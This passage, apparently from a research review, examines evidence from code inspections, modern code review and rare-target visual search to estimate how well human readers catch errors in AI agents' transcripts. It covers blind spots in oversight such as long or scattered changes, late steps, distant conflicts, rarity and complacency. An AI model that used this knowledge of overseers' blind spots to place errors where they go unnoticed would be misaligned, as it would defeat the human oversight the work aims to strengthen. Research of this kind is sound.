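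Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change was longer than 200 lines, so Smart Bear recommends 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum. The average review by Cisco's developers covered 1,280 lines, more than three times that maximum. Reviewers who read faster than 450 lines per hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, according to the original report as quoted by the blogger Mike Conley.

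The Cisco data can't support the claim in a Smart Bear Software white paper that reviewers who follow the advice will find 70% to 90% of defects, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Even the number found is uncertain, because reviewers hadn't logged their finds reliably. According to Conley, Smart Bear worked from a sample of 300 reviews and had to decide what counted as a defect.

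Another problem with the finding about long changes is that longer pieces of code may contain fewer bugs per line to begin with. McCann shows data from a Java system of over 200,000 statements in which the number of revisions per statement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a component's size. If bugs follow the same pattern, an 800-line change has half as many per line as a 200-line change, and equally good reviewers would find half as many per line. The same objection applies to the result from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where inspectors found fewer defects per page when an inspection covered more pages.

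Smart Bear also found that reviewers reported hardly any defects in the roughly 15% of reviews where the author had added explanatory notes. Writing the notes may have led authors to find and fix their own mistakes first, or reading them may have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author said. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favored the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. An agent's running commentary resembles such notes, but it can't prevent mistakes in steps the agent has already taken, so the second explanation is more of a concern for transcripts.

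### Does reading slowly help?

None of these studies randomly assigned reading speeds, not even the one at Lucent, where Porter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to teams. Careful people may read more slowly, and they might still find more bugs than others if they had to hurry.

Finding more bugs can also make a review slower, because each bug takes time to write up. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines in half an hour and finds nothing, which is 400 lines per hour. If the same reviewer had found five bugs and spent three minutes writing up each one, the review would have taken 45 minutes, or 267 lines per hour. The reviewer would have found more bugs in the slower review despite reading at the same speed.

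Weller looked into two unusually fast inspections at Bull and found that a team member hadn't prepared for one, while much of the code in the other was copied and pasted, so there was less to read. Only the first is a reason to worry about missed bugs, but the two look the same in a table of reading speeds.

Buck's comparison avoids some of these problems because every team inspected the same code, but it can't separate the effect of slow reading from the effect of careful readers. Kemerer and Paulk came closer by accounting for each developer's ability and other features of the work. They analyzed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from programmers who had learned to record their own time and defects, and reading speed still made a significant difference. Good programmers who happen to read slowly are therefore less likely to explain the whole result, though a programmer may also slow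 down on code that looks suspicious.

Reading faster must reduce detection at some point, since reviewers can't find bugs in lines they haven't looked at. Smart Bear suspects that reviewers going faster than 1,000 lines per hour aren't really reading. The evidence for a particular limit, such as 125 or 200 lines per hour, is much weaker. A limit for code also may not apply to transcripts, because they are so repetitive.

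### Reading for more than an hour

Smart Bear advises people to stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes. It got the one-hour figure by combining its other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines per hour take an hour, and it cites other studies in support. *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) includes a chart of one such study, published by Dunsmore in 2000, in which the number of defects people found dropped steeply after 60 to 90 minutes. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review*, a current teaching text, cites the same study for a stronger claim, that discovery falls "to near zero" after roughly an hour.

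Tiredness is a plausible explanation, but people also find the easy bugs first, so their finds would become rarer even if they stayed alert. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving people new material after an hour and seeing whether they start finding bugs again. Fagan observed that teams recovered after a change of activity, which points to tiredness, but gives no numbers.

In Wagner's summary of Biffl and Halling's results, readers with a checklist found 8.5% of faults in up to two hours of reading, 17.7% in two to four hours and 20.9% in four to six. These figures don't fit a sharp drop in detection after the first hour, though the readers may have taken breaks. Regular breaks take little time, so the advice to take them is sensible for people who read transcripts, but a second hour of reading is probably still useful.

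### Do inspections save money?

Fagan argued that inspections save more than they cost because errors cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project as early on. In the IBM study, design inspections saved a net 94 hours of programmers' time per thousand lines, and code inspections saved 51. A third inspection, held after programmers had tested their own parts of the code, took 20 hours more than it saved.

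Porter, Siy and Votta object that studies like this overstate the benefits and understate the costs. Many of these studies assume that every bug an inspection finds would otherwise have reached customers, or would have taken testers the average time to find. But testers would have caught some of those bugs with little effort, and many problems that inspectors report would never make the program fail. Testers also tend to run the same tests whether or not anyone has inspected the code, so finding a bug early doesn't save a fixed number of testing hours. And much of the evidence dates from the 1970s, when computer time was expensive.

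In one Hewlett-Packard project, the estimated saving from inspections depends heavily on how much time catching each defect is assumed to save. The inspections took 90 hours and found 12 critical and 78 noncritical defects. Franz and Shih assumed that catching a critical defect saved 20 hours and catching a noncritical one saved 6, which gives a net saving of (12 × 20) + (78 × 6) − 90 = 618 hours. Porter and colleagues point out that early testing on the same project found and fixed defects in about 6 hours each. If catching a critical defect also saved 6 hours, the net saving is 450 hours. If, in addition, catching noncritical defects saved nothing, the inspections took 18 hours more than they saved, although part of the 90 hours was spent on the noncritical defects.

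The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's figures also depend on which defects are counted. Its inspections took 1.6 hours to find and fix each defect, compared with 5 to 17 hours to fix one in formal testing. But most of those defects were minor. If only major defects count, inspections took 6.6 hours for each one, and the advantage over testing could be small.

The main drawback that company inspection records leave out is delay. A typical release of the software for AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people who all had to be free at the same time. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70.

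The records contain some evidence against these objections. One Bull project started without inspections and spent six hours of testing per failure. After the team introduced inspections, it spent less than an hour per defect found. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that programmers who reviewed their own work found 53% of their design defects in design reviews, with no net increase in cost. These reviews need no meeting, so they avoid the delays at AT&T. One person reading an agent's transcript would avoid them too. The objection about benefits is harder to answer, because reading transcripts saves money only when the reader catches errors that would otherwise have done harm.

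## Studies of everyday code review and what it misses

The scheduling delays at AT&T help explain why most software teams gave up formal inspections. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how code review changed. Inspection meetings seemed to add little, and contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache were too far apart to hold them. They instead posted each change to a mailing list, where anyone with the time and knowledge could reply. Google built an internal review tool in 2006, and GitHub, launched in 2008, popularized the pull request, a proposed change that colleagues comment on line by line before it joins the main code.

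This lighter kind of review still takes a lot of time. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) report that developers spend an average of six hours per week on it, and that the median wait for all the necessary approvals is about 24 hours.

Review tools store every comment and every version of the code, so researchers have far more data than they had on inspections. They study samples of review comments, trace later bugs back to the changes that reviewers approved, and ask developers about their experience. Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey (2016) surveyed 88 core developers at Mozilla. None of these methods gives a detection rate, because comments cover only the problems reviewers noticed, later bugs include only those that reviewers missed and somebody else found, and developers can't know how many bugs they overlooked.

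### What reviewers comment on

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Of the 873 programmers and testers surveyed, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But in a sample of 570 review comments, only 14% were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logical mistakes, mostly simple ones such as a wrong condition, and only 5 were about security. The sample left out comments that nobody answered, so the proportions for all comments may differ somewhat.

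The main obstacle seems to be understanding the change. Questions and answers about what the code was for were the second most common type of comment, and the programmers said finding defects takes more understanding than any other purpose of review. Some interviewees admitted they look only for obvious bugs in code they don't know. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting and overlook security problems in the same code.

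Other researchers found similar proportions. Czerwonka and colleagues report that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft point to a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and change the code later. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 problems from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% had no effect on what the software visibly did. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, Beller and colleagues (2014) classified over 1,400 changes that developers made to reviewed code and found that 75% concerned maintainability and the rest concerned function. Even in the formal inspections at Lucent, most of the recorded problems concerned style or readability.

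These figures don't support a title as strong as *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. If a change contains one serious bug and eleven confusing names, a perfect reviewer writes twelve comments, and only 8% of them are about bugs, even though the reviewer missed nothing. The figures show that reviewers put much of their effort into things other than bugs. That effort can be worthwhile for code that people will keep changing for years, but Mäntylä and Lassenius note that it makes little sense for software nobody will modify again. Nobody has to maintain a transcript after the run ends, so reporting its clumsy wording isn't useful.

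### The 54% figure from Mozilla

Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, found that 54% of reviews at Mozilla had approved a change that the researchers later linked to a bug. They identified these changes with SZZ, a method that works backwards from bug fixes. Suppose a developer rewrites line 40 of a file in March, and a reviewer approves the change. In June somebody reports a crash, and in July another developer fixes it by replacing line 40. SZZ finds the last change to line 40 before the fix, which is the March change, and marks it as the one that introduced the bug. It ignores changes made after the bug report, since they can't have caused the problem.

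Kononenko and colleagues applied this to 27,270 changes from 2013, which had gone through 28,127 reviews. The result ranged only from 54.2% for Firefox to 56.0% for its Android version across parts of the project.

The Mozilla figure is a share of reviews, so it doesn't show that reviewers miss more than half of all bugs. Nobody counted the bugs that reviewers caught, and the same figure could come from very different catch rates. Suppose 54 out of 100 changes still contain a bug after review. If 60 changes originally had one bug each, the reviewers caught 6 out of 60 bugs, or 10%. If only those 54 changes had bugs, with ten in each, and the reviewers caught nine of every ten, they caught 486 out of 540, or 90%.

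The tracing also flags some sound changes and misses some faulty ones. Mozilla's bug tracker includes requests for new features, and Kononenko and colleagues treated these as bugs too, so a change can look faulty only because a developer later rewrote one of its lines to add a feature. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 39 of 429 traced changes (9%) involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. SZZ traces only the lines that a fix removes, so it misses many errors of omission, such as a missing check, that are fixed just by adding code.

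Earlier researchers who traced bugs in a similar way linked 30% and 42% of Mozilla's changes to later bugs, and 10% to 74% of changes in other projects. Without review, the share at Mozilla might well have been higher than 54%. Bavota and Russo's *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* cites research in which the parts of a program with more reviewed changes tended to need fewer fixes after release.

### Security bugs that escaped in Chromium OS

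Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied security bugs that reviewers caught or missed in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words, checked the results by hand, and found 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a security bug. They also traced 239 security bugs from the project's bug tracker back to 374 reviews that had missed them.

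Reviewers missed the bug in 374 of these 890 reviews (42%), but this isn't a miss rate either, because the researchers searched for missed and caught bugs separately. The percentage therefore depends partly on how well each search worked. Comparing different kinds of bug is more informative.

| Kind of security bug | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
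| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (parts running at once interfere) | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation, such as a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Outside data accepted without proper checks | 9 | 72 |
| Wrong people or programs allowed access | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| No proper check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers catch bugs they can recognize from a few lines of code, and miss bugs that require running the program or understanding much more of it. The search words may exaggerate this contrast, because they included "strcpy", a dangerous function, and "race", but no group of words for input validation in general. However, they did include a group for access control, and reviewers still missed most access control bugs. The result for unchecked data also agrees with the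 experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which many reviewers missed a planted bug of this kind even after a warning.

Race conditions are an exception to the pattern, because finding one usually requires a reviewer to think about two pieces of code at once. Either the search was particularly good at finding comments about race conditions, or Chromium OS reviewers had learned to look for them.

Catching a bug in review also doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a useful comment may lead to an incomplete repair, or to a good one that somebody later reverses. One Mozilla developer complained to Kononenko and colleagues that reviewers ask for changes with "no guarantee that the person fixed" them.

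### Large changes and unfamiliar code

Longer changes at Mozilla were more likely to be linked to later bugs. Assuming that Kononenko and colleagues used natural logarithms, a 340-line change was about 23 percentage points more likely to be linked to a later bug than an otherwise similar 34-line change. Some of this difference would exist even if reviewers caught the same share of bugs in every change, because longer changes usually start with more bugs and so are more likely to have one left.

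There is better evidence that reviewers give each file less attention when a change is large. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any particular file received a comment fell by 8.7%, so ten additional files reduced them by about 60%. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments began to fall noticeably in reviews with 20 or more files.

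Rahman and colleagues found that over 60% of the files in pull requests with two or three files were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 35% in those with ten files and over 59% in those with more than twenty. They suggest that small changes give reviewers too little context, but such a sharp dip at ten files could also come from a few unusual projects.

Developers sometimes put several unrelated edits into one change, which should make the change harder to review. None of these studies measured this effect directly. The closest measure is the number of directories a change touched, which was the strongest predictor of missed security bugs in Chromium OS. Each additional directory multiplied the odds of catching the bug by 0.76. At that rate, a 50% chance of catching a bug in a change to one directory would fall to 43% with two directories and 31% with four. But changes that touched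 more directories also tended to contain more code, so Paul and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of scattered edits from that of size.

Reviewers give more useful feedback on code they know. At Microsoft, developers considered 33% of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer was seeing that part of the code for the first time, and about 67% by the third time. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of respondents said unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which was generally deeper and more detailed.

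General experience is a less consistent predictor of review quality. Experienced reviewers at Mozilla approved slightly fewer faulty changes, but in Chromium OS those who had done more reviews were more likely to miss security bugs, possibly because they received harder changes or had less time for each. Reviewers who had done a large share of the earlier reviews of the same file did better. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, reports that knowledge of the relevant part of a system is a good indicator of review quality. Transcript readers might therefore do better if each were always given the same kind of task.

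Workload matters too, but apparently only a little. Under the same assumption about logarithms, a Mozilla reviewer with ten pending requests was about 4 percentage points more likely to approve a faulty change than one with none. The best of these models explained only about 17% of the variation in which reviews let bugs through.

### The order of the files

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this affects what they find. The researchers asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change to five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, as they normally would. Without telling the participants, the researchers had planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and randomly decided which bug came first.

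One bug was in a shop's discount rule. A comment above the code said that customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to those above level 2. The bug was found by 34 of 56 participants (61%) when this file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost. Of those who saw that file first, 52% found the bug, compared with 43% of those who saw it last.

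The difference was statistically significant for the discount bug but not for the shipping bug, though the experiment is too small to show that position matters for only one of them. Participants also had the first file on screen for longer than the last, 8.6 minutes on average against 6.1. Yet over 70% of them thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

Fregnan and colleagues describe the effect on the discount bug as 64% lower odds of finding it. Odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who didn't, so they fell from 34/22, or 1.55, to 18/32, or 0.56. The chance of finding the bug fell by less, about two fifths. Rahman and colleagues misquote this result as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected.

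Averaged over both positions, participants found each bug a little less than half the time, within the 40% to 60% range from the older experiments on code reading. This is probably the best available estimate for everyday review. It may be somewhat high, because the researchers excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task, and such people also approve changes in real workplaces.

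Rahman and colleagues looked for the same effect in real projects and found a much smaller one. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. Files later involved in a bug fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. That difference is tiny (0.044 standard deviations), though statistically significant with 756,814 file records.

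Their measure of missed bugs is crude. They counted a file as faulty if, in the next pull request to change it, a commit affecting that file had a word such as "fix" or "error" in its description. The fix may have had nothing to do with the earlier change, and such noise could hide much of a real effect. File position is also tied to the size of the pull request, since only one with at least thirty files has a thirtieth file. The experiment is better evidence that order matters, while the project data suggest that changing the order wouldn't prevent many bugs.

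Transcripts are chronological, so someone who starts at the top may pay less attention to the later steps. But several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study looked mainly at the final result, and readers who do this may pay the least attention to the middle of the run.

### Errors that reviewers see and miss

Reviewers are best at catching errors that are visible in the changed lines. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers mostly commented on simple logical slips, such as unhandled special cases, and made few remarks about deeper problems. Most of the security bugs that Chromium OS reviewers caught were also visible in the changed lines.

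An error is harder to see when it arises from two distant parts of the code that don't fit together. For example, if code uses a resource after releasing it, the release and the later use can each look fine on their own. In an experiment by Baum and colleagues, cited by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers with better working memory were more effective at finding bugs spread over several places, but memory made little difference for other bugs.

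Omissions can be hard to see because there is no wrong line to look at. Still, both bugs in the file-order experiment were omissions, and about half of the participants found each one. The comment above the discount rule described what the code should do, and one case in the shipping code lacked an instruction that all the others had. Reviewers probably do much worse when nothing nearby indicates that something is missing, as with many of the unchecked inputs in Chromium OS.

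Wrong assumptions are also easy to miss, because a reviewer may share them. Reviewers missed all 13 Chromium OS cases in which the code trusted data without properly checking that it was authentic.

The researchers studied code, so the transcript examples in this table are only analogies.

| Kind of error | How code reviewers do | Analogy: a similar error in an agent's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instruction in a changed line | Usually see it | The agent runs a command that deletes the folder it was supposed to copy |
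| Slip next to text that contradicts it | About half see it | The agent writes down €84 for 400 chairs, just below a page that offers this price only above 500 |
| Missing check that nothing nearby calls for | Often miss it | The agent never looks up the delivery charge |
| Conflict between distant parts | Often miss it | At step 8 the agent reads that an offer ends on Friday, and at step 70 it schedules the order for Monday |
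| Wrong assumption | Often miss it | The agent takes a reseller's website for the manufacturer's and trusts its warranty terms |

More readable transcripts would help most with the slip, because the evidence is already in the transcript. They would help less with the delivery charge, because a clear account of what the agent did doesn't include what it should have done. To catch the expiring offer, a reader needs something that connects steps 8 and 70, even if the agent describes both clearly. In a multi-agent pipeline, those steps may be in different transcripts.

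### Teaching and deterrence

Defenders of code review say finding bugs is only part of its purpose. Sixteen of the 17 people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said they also reviewed code to learn or to teach. Reviewers learn how the code works, so the team doesn't depend on a single expert, and authors pick up better techniques. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 62.3% of respondents strongly agreed that review makes software more maintainable, and another 29.5% somewhat agreed. Many explained that review makes more people familiar with the code.

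Review may also prevent carelessness, because programmers know a colleague will read their work. One Microsoft manager said having to explain code to peers raises the standard of coding, and considered this more important than the result of the review. Others valued review because it stops people from making changes in secret. Comment counts and bug tracing can't measure this benefit, since a bug the programmer avoided never reaches the reviewer.

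Readers of transcripts can still learn where an agent tends to go wrong, and they may need that knowledge more than code reviewers do, because they have no human author to ask. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes replacing most human review with agents and argues that agents can explain their changes on demand. But Monperrus concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations through which people pass on knowledge, and recommends mentoring and pair programming to compensate.

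The benefits of code review to the author carry over less well to agents. A programmer will probably remember an embarrassing mistake, but an agent usually starts its next run with no memory of what a reader said about the last one, unless somebody adds the lesson to its instructions or uses it in training. An agent also has no reputation among colleagues to protect, so there is little reason to expect occasional reading to make it more careful, as it might make a person. The people who assign tasks to agents do have reputations, and they may write clearer instructions if they know a colleague will read the transcript.

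## Experiments on searching for rare errors

Nearly all participants in the experiments on code had at least one bug to find. Bugs are common in everyday code review too, but serious errors in the transcripts of a good agent are rare. If the agent makes a serious error in one run out of a hundred, a person who reads five transcripts a day will come across about one a month.

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence for it comes from pictures rather than text.

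### Rare targets in pictures

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, and asked whether each one contained a tool. People could look at each picture until they answered, and then learned whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "no" correctly start giving up sooner, often in less time than it usually takes to find a tool.

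Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often saw the tool but pressed "no" out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they ran a similar experiment with 20 people and gave half of them a key for correcting their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 31% at 2% prevalence. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. People took less than three seconds to answer on average, so a habit of pressing "no" could cause many misses. Someone who spends twenty minutes on a transcript is unlikely to make that kind of mistake.

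The effect was much larger in a phone game whose players search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. But if people miss certain kinds of items because those kinds are rare, a reader who often catches agents misquoting prices could still overlook a rarer error, such as an invented source.

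### Why a sensible reader reports less

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect a detection rate: how well a reader can tell errors from correct work, and how much evidence the reader wants before reporting an error. The theory models the reader's suspicion of each transcript as a number, which averages 0 for correct transcripts and d′ ("dee-prime") for transcripts with an error. Suspicion for each kind of transcript follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a larger d′ means less overlap between the two curves. The reader reports an error whenever suspicion is above some threshold.

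Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give a formula for the best place to put the threshold. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, it works out as:

best threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(correct transcripts ÷ transcripts with an error) ÷ d′

For a reader with d′ = 2, if half of the transcripts contain an error, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1. About 84% of the errors are above it, along with 16% of the correct transcripts. If only 1% contain an error, there are 99 correct transcripts for each wrong one, and the logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. The best threshold is then 1 + 4.6/2 = 3.3, and only about 10% of the errors are above it, even though the reader is just as good at telling errors from correct work.

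The new threshold catches only 10% of errors, but it leads to far fewer wrong judgments than the old one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain an error. With the old threshold, the reader would catch 84 errors and wrongly report about 1,570 correct transcripts. With the new one, the reader would catch 10 errors, miss 90 and wrongly report 5 correct transcripts, for a total of 95 wrong judgments. Somebody who reported nothing would make 100, so under these assumptions even the best possible reading is barely worth doing.

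In practice, a missed error is often much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the 99 in the formula becomes about 5, and the best threshold is much lower.

| Situation, with d′ = 2 | Threshold | Errors caught | Correct work reported as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence, equal costs | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% prevalence, equal costs | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% prevalence, a miss is 20 times as bad | 1.8 | 58% | 3.6% |
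| 1% prevalence, reader moves only halfway to 3.3 | 2.1 | 44% | 1.6% |

The last row is there because people usually shift their thresholds less than the formula recommends, as Locke and Robinson point out. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. People learned from some hints that one side was three times as likely to be right, and from others that a correct answer on one side would earn three times as many points. The formula recommends the same shift in both cases, but people shifted their thresholds less for the points. Telling readers that missing an error is serious may therefore not fully offset the effect of errors being rare.

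*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of the evidence, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It also found that rarity mainly changes people's threshold for reporting a target. People required far more evidence when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. The size of the change in threshold is less certain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

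### Radiologists at work

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, at least in the best study of them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six.

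The two settings differed in prevalence, and the radiologists also knew that the second one was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Still, something besides the threshold may have changed, because a threshold change alone should have lowered false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell to 20%. With only 50 healthy cases, that difference could also be chance.

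On the scale used above, the radiologists' threshold rose by about 0.4, far less than the ideal. Under the formula, it should rise by more than 2.5 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. That figure doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as long as the ratio is the same in both settings.

Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices across studies. One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which describes a search for lesions in which rarity didn't increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Another is *Hip fracture or not?*, in which specialists reading X-rays became more cautious when fractures were rare, while doctors from other fields reported more fractures.

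Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward caution in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they did the opposite and stretched the category to include milder cases. Readers of agents' transcripts rarely get immediate feedback, so some may start reporting trivial flaws instead of becoming too cautious.

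### What reduces the effect

Making people search more carefully has mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which researchers forced people to wait before answering, filmed them, or used eye tracking to show them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. None of these methods removed the low-prevalence effect, and having two people search gave mixed results.

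A majority vote among several readers can miss more errors than one reader would alone. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which individuals missed more than half of the rare cases when these made up 10% of the total, and pooling their judgments didn't help. If three people each independently miss 55% of errors, their majority vote misses 57%. An office would catch more errors by acting on a report from any one reader, though it would also get more false alarms.

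Planting extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had people search for rare letters among similar ones and added "probes", extra displays that the researchers knew contained a target. In the last of their four experiments, people found 74.4% of the real targets with probes and 68.7% without them. Most of the gain came from the letter that appeared in most of the probes. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

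The "canaries" that Mitchell and colleagues suggest for checking whether an overseer is alert might therefore also help the overseer find real errors, if they resemble those errors. Many canaries could be needed, since one display in six was a probe in Becker and colleagues' first experiment. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and others, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms.

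Changing the question makes an even bigger difference. When Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, the prevalence effect disappeared. An office could similarly ask for the most doubtful step in each transcript, but somebody would then have to decide whether that step is wrong. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added such a decision to the letter-search version of this task, the prevalence effect returned.

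### Fading attention and too much trust

Fading attention during a long watch can also look like the prevalence effect. Norman Mackworth tested this in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). People spent two hours watching a clock hand that moved in small steps, and reported its rare double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, then got only slightly worse. The double jumps were equally rare throughout, so prevalence can't explain the decline.

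Unlike a double jump, which is gone in a moment, a transcript stays on the screen, so a reader whose mind wanders can go back, but only after noticing that it has wandered. Lapses of attention may also contribute to the prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence among 60 people and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

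The second problem is complacency, which means checking an automatic system too little because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). People in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four fifths. People with no other tasks monitored the system well, so complacency seems to occur when people have other work and the system appears reliable.

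An office can partly tell these problems apart by seeing which remedies work. Breaks should help with fading attention, and removing other duties should help with complacency. Neither remedy makes errors more common, so a fresh and undistracted reader may still want too much evidence before reporting one. An agent that is usually right can cause all three problems at once. In one experiment with a coding agent, people caught fewer errors after seeing it complete a task correctly.

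### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Skilled readers can still do fairly well when targets are rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and screening found 73.8% of the cancers. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and screening found 80.5%. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

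The trial counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screenings or within two years of the last one. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening, so the radiologists probably missed fewer than 26.2% of the visible ones. The rates imply that about 7 in 1,000 women in the group without AI had cancer. The radiologists found about 5 of those 7 cancers and raised about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women.

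Readers this accurate would find only about 35% of the cancers if they followed the formula and treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The radiologists found twice as many because screening programs accept several false alarms for each cancer they find. Transcript readers might also do much better than the 10% in the example if their managers told them that false alarms are acceptable.

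### From scans to transcripts

Airport screeners spend about 3 to 5 seconds on a bag, and radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, according to Fleck and Mitroff. Reading a transcript takes many minutes. The habit of pressing "no" probably doesn't carry over to transcripts, but the habit of giving up early probably does, since a reader who expects to find nothing can skim the second half. Attention also has more time to fade during a long transcript.

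The threshold should matter for text too, but a transcript reader can check a suspicion before reporting it. In the chair example, opening the supplier's page would take a minute and settle the question. The important threshold is therefore how suspicious readers must be before they check. It can be low when checks are quick, but it will be higher if a check means repeating half of the agent's work.

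Many mistakes in transcripts are harmless, as in the successful debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, so readers soon learn that most oddities don't matter. An AI monitor could select transcripts for people to read that are more likely to contain serious errors, though its false alarms would limit the improvement.

These differences make it hard to say how far detection would fall. In the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, Fleck and Mitroff (without the correction key), and Evans and colleagues, people found 75% to 80% as many targets at low prevalence as at 50% prevalence. If the same proportion held for a transcript reader who catches half of the errors when they are common, that reader would catch 38% to 40% of rare ones. If the reader's threshold for reporting an error instead rose by the same distance on the bell curve as in those experiments, the reader would catch only 17% to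 26%. The lack of immediate feedback is a reason to expect the smaller drop, but the length of transcripts and the agent's good record could easily make the drop larger.

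## Experiments in which people check an AI agent's work

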